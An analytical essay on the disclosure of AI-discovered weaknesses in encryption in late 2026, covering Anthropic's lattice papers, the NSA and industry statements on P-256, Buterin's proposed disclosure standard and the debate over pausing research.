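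On November 29 an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted only the name of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, and a link to its website. The group's 21 members are leading cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break in encryption. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, and Weis had to explain that it wasn't an announcement or an "intentional vague post", according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

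The same day, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's paper, which he said he knew about from a briefing. A hash hides the text, but people can hash guesses and see whether one matches. Careful users prevent this by adding random characters to the text before hashing it. Hoskinson hadn't, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title.

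Anthropic published the papers that evening. The main one describes how a quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems faster than anyone had thought possible, but only for problems far larger than those used in practice. The review group said that breaking today's standards this way would take a "galactic" number of operations, a number with at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The group recommended continuing the switch to the new standards.

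The release annoyed many people. A cryptocurrency executive called it "a complete NOTHINGBURGER that scared a bunch of people for no reason". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why it was up to "random folks like me" to reassure owners of cryptocurrency (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)).

Kobeissi has a point, since two weeks is a short time for experts to check four papers and publishing unchecked results might have caused more alarm. But once the rumours had started, Anthropic could have announced that a theoretical result was coming and that it affected no system in use. Aaronson had already said much the same, but Anthropic could have said it with more authority.

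In *How to Respond Not if but When*, published in *Tech Policy Press*, Knodel (2026) points out that people took the existence of an expert panel as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel thinks everyone should have waited for the disclosure. Waiting would have been wise, but it is hard for people who have money or secrets at stake and have just heard the word "bombshells".

The anticlimax also made the next warning harder to believe. Some people concluded that the rumours were baseless, but less than 48 hours later the US government announced that they had some basis.

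### The two statements of December 2

The NSA issued its own warning that day and signed a calmer joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

| | NSA's own warning | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems | Industry and the general public |
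| Size of the threat | "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
| Request | "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum encryption | Government and industry should upgrade quickly |

ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* told readers that the government saw no immediate threat but that "its own NSA disagrees", although the NSA had signed both warnings.

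The statements are consistent if "and" is taken literally. The agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so there could still be a present threat to a few targets or a later one to many. A reader in a hurry may take the phrase to mean "neither immediate nor widespread", which rules out both possibilities.

*Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, from Firefox maker Mozilla, takes the words literally and assumes that a wealthy state might now be able to break at least one common form of encryption. It calls this an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda suggests much the same in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), and adds that the threat could become widespread if the attack improves.

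Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the statements were "answering different questions". Suppose a diplomatic message has to stay secret for 15 years, and attackers will be able to break its encryption five years from now. The threat isn't immediate in the sense that nobody can read the message today. But anyone who copies it today will be able to read it then, ten years too early. If the foreign ministry takes three years to switch to new encryption, everything it sends in that time is exposed in the same way.

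Both explanations may be right. Unlike Povolny's, Mozilla's requires that some attack already works, and the public statements aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

The agencies also wrote "SI", short for "super intelligence", where most people would write "AI". Someone who looked up "SI" might conclude that the government was announcing that superintelligence had arrived.

Anthropic had published its lattice papers two days earlier, which added to the confusion. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it wasn't clear whether the government meant those papers. They noticed two signs that it didn't: the NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural, and it left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged. The investor Nic Carter thought the NSA might be worried either about the lattice result or that a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack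 existing encryption (The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026).

British officials cleared this up by telling journalists that the undisclosed discoveries were separate from Anthropic's published ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption*. The American agencies could have said the same. That would have told attackers very little and spared engineers from wondering whether the new standards were safe to adopt.

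### "We can't give you all the details"

Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a short statement supporting the government's guidance. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He asked people not to ignore or underestimate it and added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet" (La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*).

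Prince at least admitted that he was leaving something out, so nobody could mistake his silence for ignorance. But listeners can't judge a "big deal" without knowing what it is, so they have to trust him. Cloudflare also sells services that help websites use newer encryption, which will make some people suspicious even if his warning was sincere.

Outsiders soon tried to work out the details. The NSA had advised operators to look for certain methods, including elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521. Valsorda noticed that the methods included P-256, a smaller curve widely used on the web, but not RSA. He concluded that P-256 and similar curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

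The list alone is weak evidence, because the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, so P-256 would probably have been missing anyway, as Kobeissi's consultancy pointed out that day. But an NBC News source later said that unreleased research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break P-256 and another curve, Curve25519, and that RSA was unaffected (HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*). On December 3 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, as cryptographers use the word.

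Google and Mozilla then announced that their browsers would move away from P-256. Mozilla says nobody told it what the discoveries were. It was responding to the same public clues as everyone else, so its decision does little to confirm the warnings. Google signed the industry statement and may have known more.

Engineers who relied on these hints to decide how to replace a P-256 certificate that week got conflicting advice. Valsorda recommended RSA as a temporary substitute where no post-quantum method was available, while Prince told people to assume that RSA was affected too, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince*. Prince may have meant this as a precaution, since a quantum computer would break both RSA and P-256.

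Jokes and rumours filled some of the gap. On December 4 the former fund manager Martin Shkreli claimed there was a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem quantum computers can. Such a proof would threaten both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had to deny the claim.

### Buterin's minimum standard

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, criticised the December 2 announcements as "vagueposting", or hinting online at something important without saying what it is. He proposed that anyone who gives such a warning should at least name the affected algorithms and the size of the effect.

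The day after Anthropic published its lattice papers, Buterin could say which alternatives the attack didn't affect and ask researchers to develop others as a backup. After the government's warning, there was much less that he or any other outsider could usefully do.

The size of the effect matters because cryptographers call a method "broken" when someone finds an attack faster than the method was supposed to allow, even if the attack is still hopelessly slow. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 steps. Imagine an attacker who can carry out a billion billion steps a second:

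| Steps needed | Time to break one key |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | About 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About 14 days |
| 2^64 | About 18 seconds |

Every case in the table except the first would count as a break of P-256. A bank could plan an orderly replacement in the second case but would need to act at once in the last.

Even these figures may not be enough. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) asks what an attacker needs besides the public key. An attack that requires many signatures from one device mostly threatens devices that sign often. If the attacker needs only a huge, reusable table, the first break might take a lot of computation and later ones little.

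The case against the standard is that naming an algorithm is an attention hazard, because it tells skilled attackers where to look. Researchers have studied elliptic curves for decades, and many may have given up on finding a much faster attack. Official confirmation that one exists would give them, and anyone with a strong AI model, a good reason to look for it. The web was also poorly prepared. A little more than half of the website certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

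But the NSA had to give operators a list of methods to look for, and the list led people to P-256. Cryptography has only a few common methods, so even a list of safe ones helps people work out which are unsafe. By December 3 any competent intelligence service could have read the public blog posts, so refusing to name elliptic curves after that probably did little to hinder capable attackers, although it left them less than certain. The refusal also left defenders guessing about RSA.

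The size of the effect is more sensitive. An exact figure could tell a foreign government whether an attack is worth the money and how much it could still improve its own method. The agencies could have given a rough category instead, such as that only a few governments could afford an attack and that they expected this to remain true for at least a year. This may be roughly what they meant by "immediate and widespread".

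Buterin's standard therefore seems right for the names, at least once the guesses were public, but too strict for the size if it requires an exact number. A line listing the common methods that the findings don't affect would also help.

The disclosure also left out some people who could help. Cloudflare got a briefing, but Mozilla, which decides what encryption millions of browsers accept, says it learned nothing about the nature of the discoveries. Mozilla still chose sensible precautions. It was still weighing whether to move parts of Firefox to stronger versions of the old methods or straight to post-quantum ones, and details of the attack would have made that choice easier.

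### Whether people knew what to do

The vagueness about the algorithms was deliberate, but specialists got fairly precise instructions. The NSA's technical advisory set out six steps, starting with an inventory of where an organisation uses encryption. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that operators should upgrade to a newer version of TLS, the system that protects web connections, because this often requires only a change of settings. They should then reissue certificates and isolate any equipment they can't upgrade.

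This was probably the most useful part of the affair. A network engineer could start work without knowing what the AI had found, because quantum computers already made the steps worth taking.

The joint statement gave companies much less guidance. It contains no timelines or technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. US agencies already had to upgrade key exchange on their most important systems by the end of 2030, digital signatures by the end of 2031, and everything else by 2035 (MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). A hospital manager who read that upgrades should be quick couldn't tell whether that meant 2027 or 2030.

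Companies soon announced dates. On March 15, 2027, Google's Chrome will stop trusting certificates signed with an issuer's P-256 key, and visitors to affected sites will see a full-page warning. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to move their systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Outsiders can check these commitments, unlike most of what the companies wrote in their August cyber-defence letter.

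A lay reader couldn't do much with either government statement. The NSA's warning sounds alarming, but it gives people who don't run national security systems no way to respond. The joint statement is more comforting, but readers can't tell from it whether medical records that someone copied last year are safe.

Ollie Whitehouse, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave a much better answer. He said people should not worry about the security of their bank accounts, and that most individuals and small businesses could rely on their technology suppliers to handle the upgrade. He could have added one request, to install updates when they arrive. An American version might have read:

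> AI has found weaknesses in some of the encryption in use today. We don't expect criminals to be able to use them soon. Your bank and your software makers are replacing the weak encryption, so please install updates. Organisations that keep long-term secrets should switch to the new encryption now.

This names no algorithm and gives no figure. It would not have satisfied Buterin, but most people would have known from it whether they needed to do anything. Whoever issued it would have to be confident in its claim about the criminals.

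### The December 5 statement

On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

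This answered several questions that the government had left open, and in plainer language. It also makes clear that part of the vagueness was a choice. Some of the wording still needs care, though:

- The companies write that the weaknesses "aren’t an immediate threat to the public". This avoids the confusing "immediate and widespread", but it doesn't rule out an immediate threat to an embassy or an army.
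- They also write that the weaknesses "have always existed", a phrase that made the headline of Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). A lay reader may find this reassuring, as if nothing had changed. But a lock that was always easy to pick becomes less safe when somebody discovers the trick.

By withholding the discovery dates, the companies also make it hard to judge whether they reported the weaknesses "promptly", as they say. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government released the emails, so outsiders could calculate that OpenAI had waited 29 days. The companies may have a security reason for withholding the dates, which could reveal which models made the discoveries and how quickly others might follow.

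### Should the research slow down?

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about this, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' December 5 statement did not announce a pause, and AFP took it as a sign that they were continuing.

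They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week for disclosing findings carefully but not slowing research. She reasoned that nobody can count on discoveries staying inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses and tell nobody. People also come to trust an encryption method when it survives attacks, so research that fails to break it is useful too.

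The companies' own experience supports Goldwasser's view. Two rival laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too. This isn't proof, because few organisations have models as strong as theirs.

A pause could still help if defenders used the time. Suppose other countries are a year behind and the most important systems need six months to switch. Stopping work on a stronger attack for those six months would reduce the danger of a leak and barely hinder defenders, who already know what to replace. The sensible policy may be to slow that work and speed up testing of the new standards, since everyone is about to depend on them.

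OpenAI seems to have been more cautious in private than its December 5 statement suggests. According to int08h, *The Information* reported on November 30 that Mark Chen had recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". That instruction is compatible with the statement if OpenAI meant to leave such work to a small, secure team. But people who read only its public argument against slowing research would not have guessed that OpenAI had already restricted some of its own.

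### What the fall in Bitcoin can tell us

Bitcoin was at a two-year low on December 3, and shares in cryptocurrency companies fell as well. These declines may not be a good measure of the harm done by vague warnings.

But investors may have been reacting to the discovery itself. Bitcoin's owners sign payments using a 256-bit elliptic curve, though not P-256, so they had good reason to care about a weakness in such curves. A clear statement that mentioned elliptic curves might have pushed the price down further. Rumours had also unsettled cryptocurrency investors since November, and Bitcoin's price changes for many other reasons.

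Measuring the effect of the wording would require comparing people who read different versions of the same warning. Traders in a market see every version at once, along with the rumours and everyone else's reactions, so the market's response doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

### How Anthropic published its July results

Anthropic had already openly disclosed other weaknesses in encryption on July 28, 2026. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, and on a weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers.

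This disclosure would have passed Buterin's test easily. Anthropic named both algorithms and explained that breaking the smallest version of HAWK would take about 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, about 67 million times fewer. The attack on AES was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but worked only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Anthropic published full papers and code that demonstrated the HAWK attack, and said no system in use needed to change.

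It had also told HAWK's designers privately in June, so they had time to check the result. The designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

Openness was much easier in July because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. Attackers could not use the paper against anyone, and other cryptographers could check it for mistakes. The November lattice papers were nearly as safe to publish because they described an attack that needs an impossibly large quantum computer. The December findings are riskier to publish because they weaken encryption that billions of people may depend on. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Anthropic had simply become more secretive.

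Anthropic had anticipated this problem in July, when it wrote that researchers should consider how to react if an AI found weaknesses with "an immediate real-world impact", and asked universities, governments and industry to help find an answer. By December the companies and the government had to improvise at least part of that answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not given a date for publishing their findings. A researcher who reports a software flaw can give the maker 90 days to fix it before publishing, but no single maker can replace an encryption method that half the web uses, so a much longer delay may be justified. The companies could still say what they are waiting for, such as the major browsers dropping the weak methods, and promise to publish the affected algorithms and the size of the effect once that happens. They could also publish a properly protected hash of their findings now,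 so people can later check what the companies knew.
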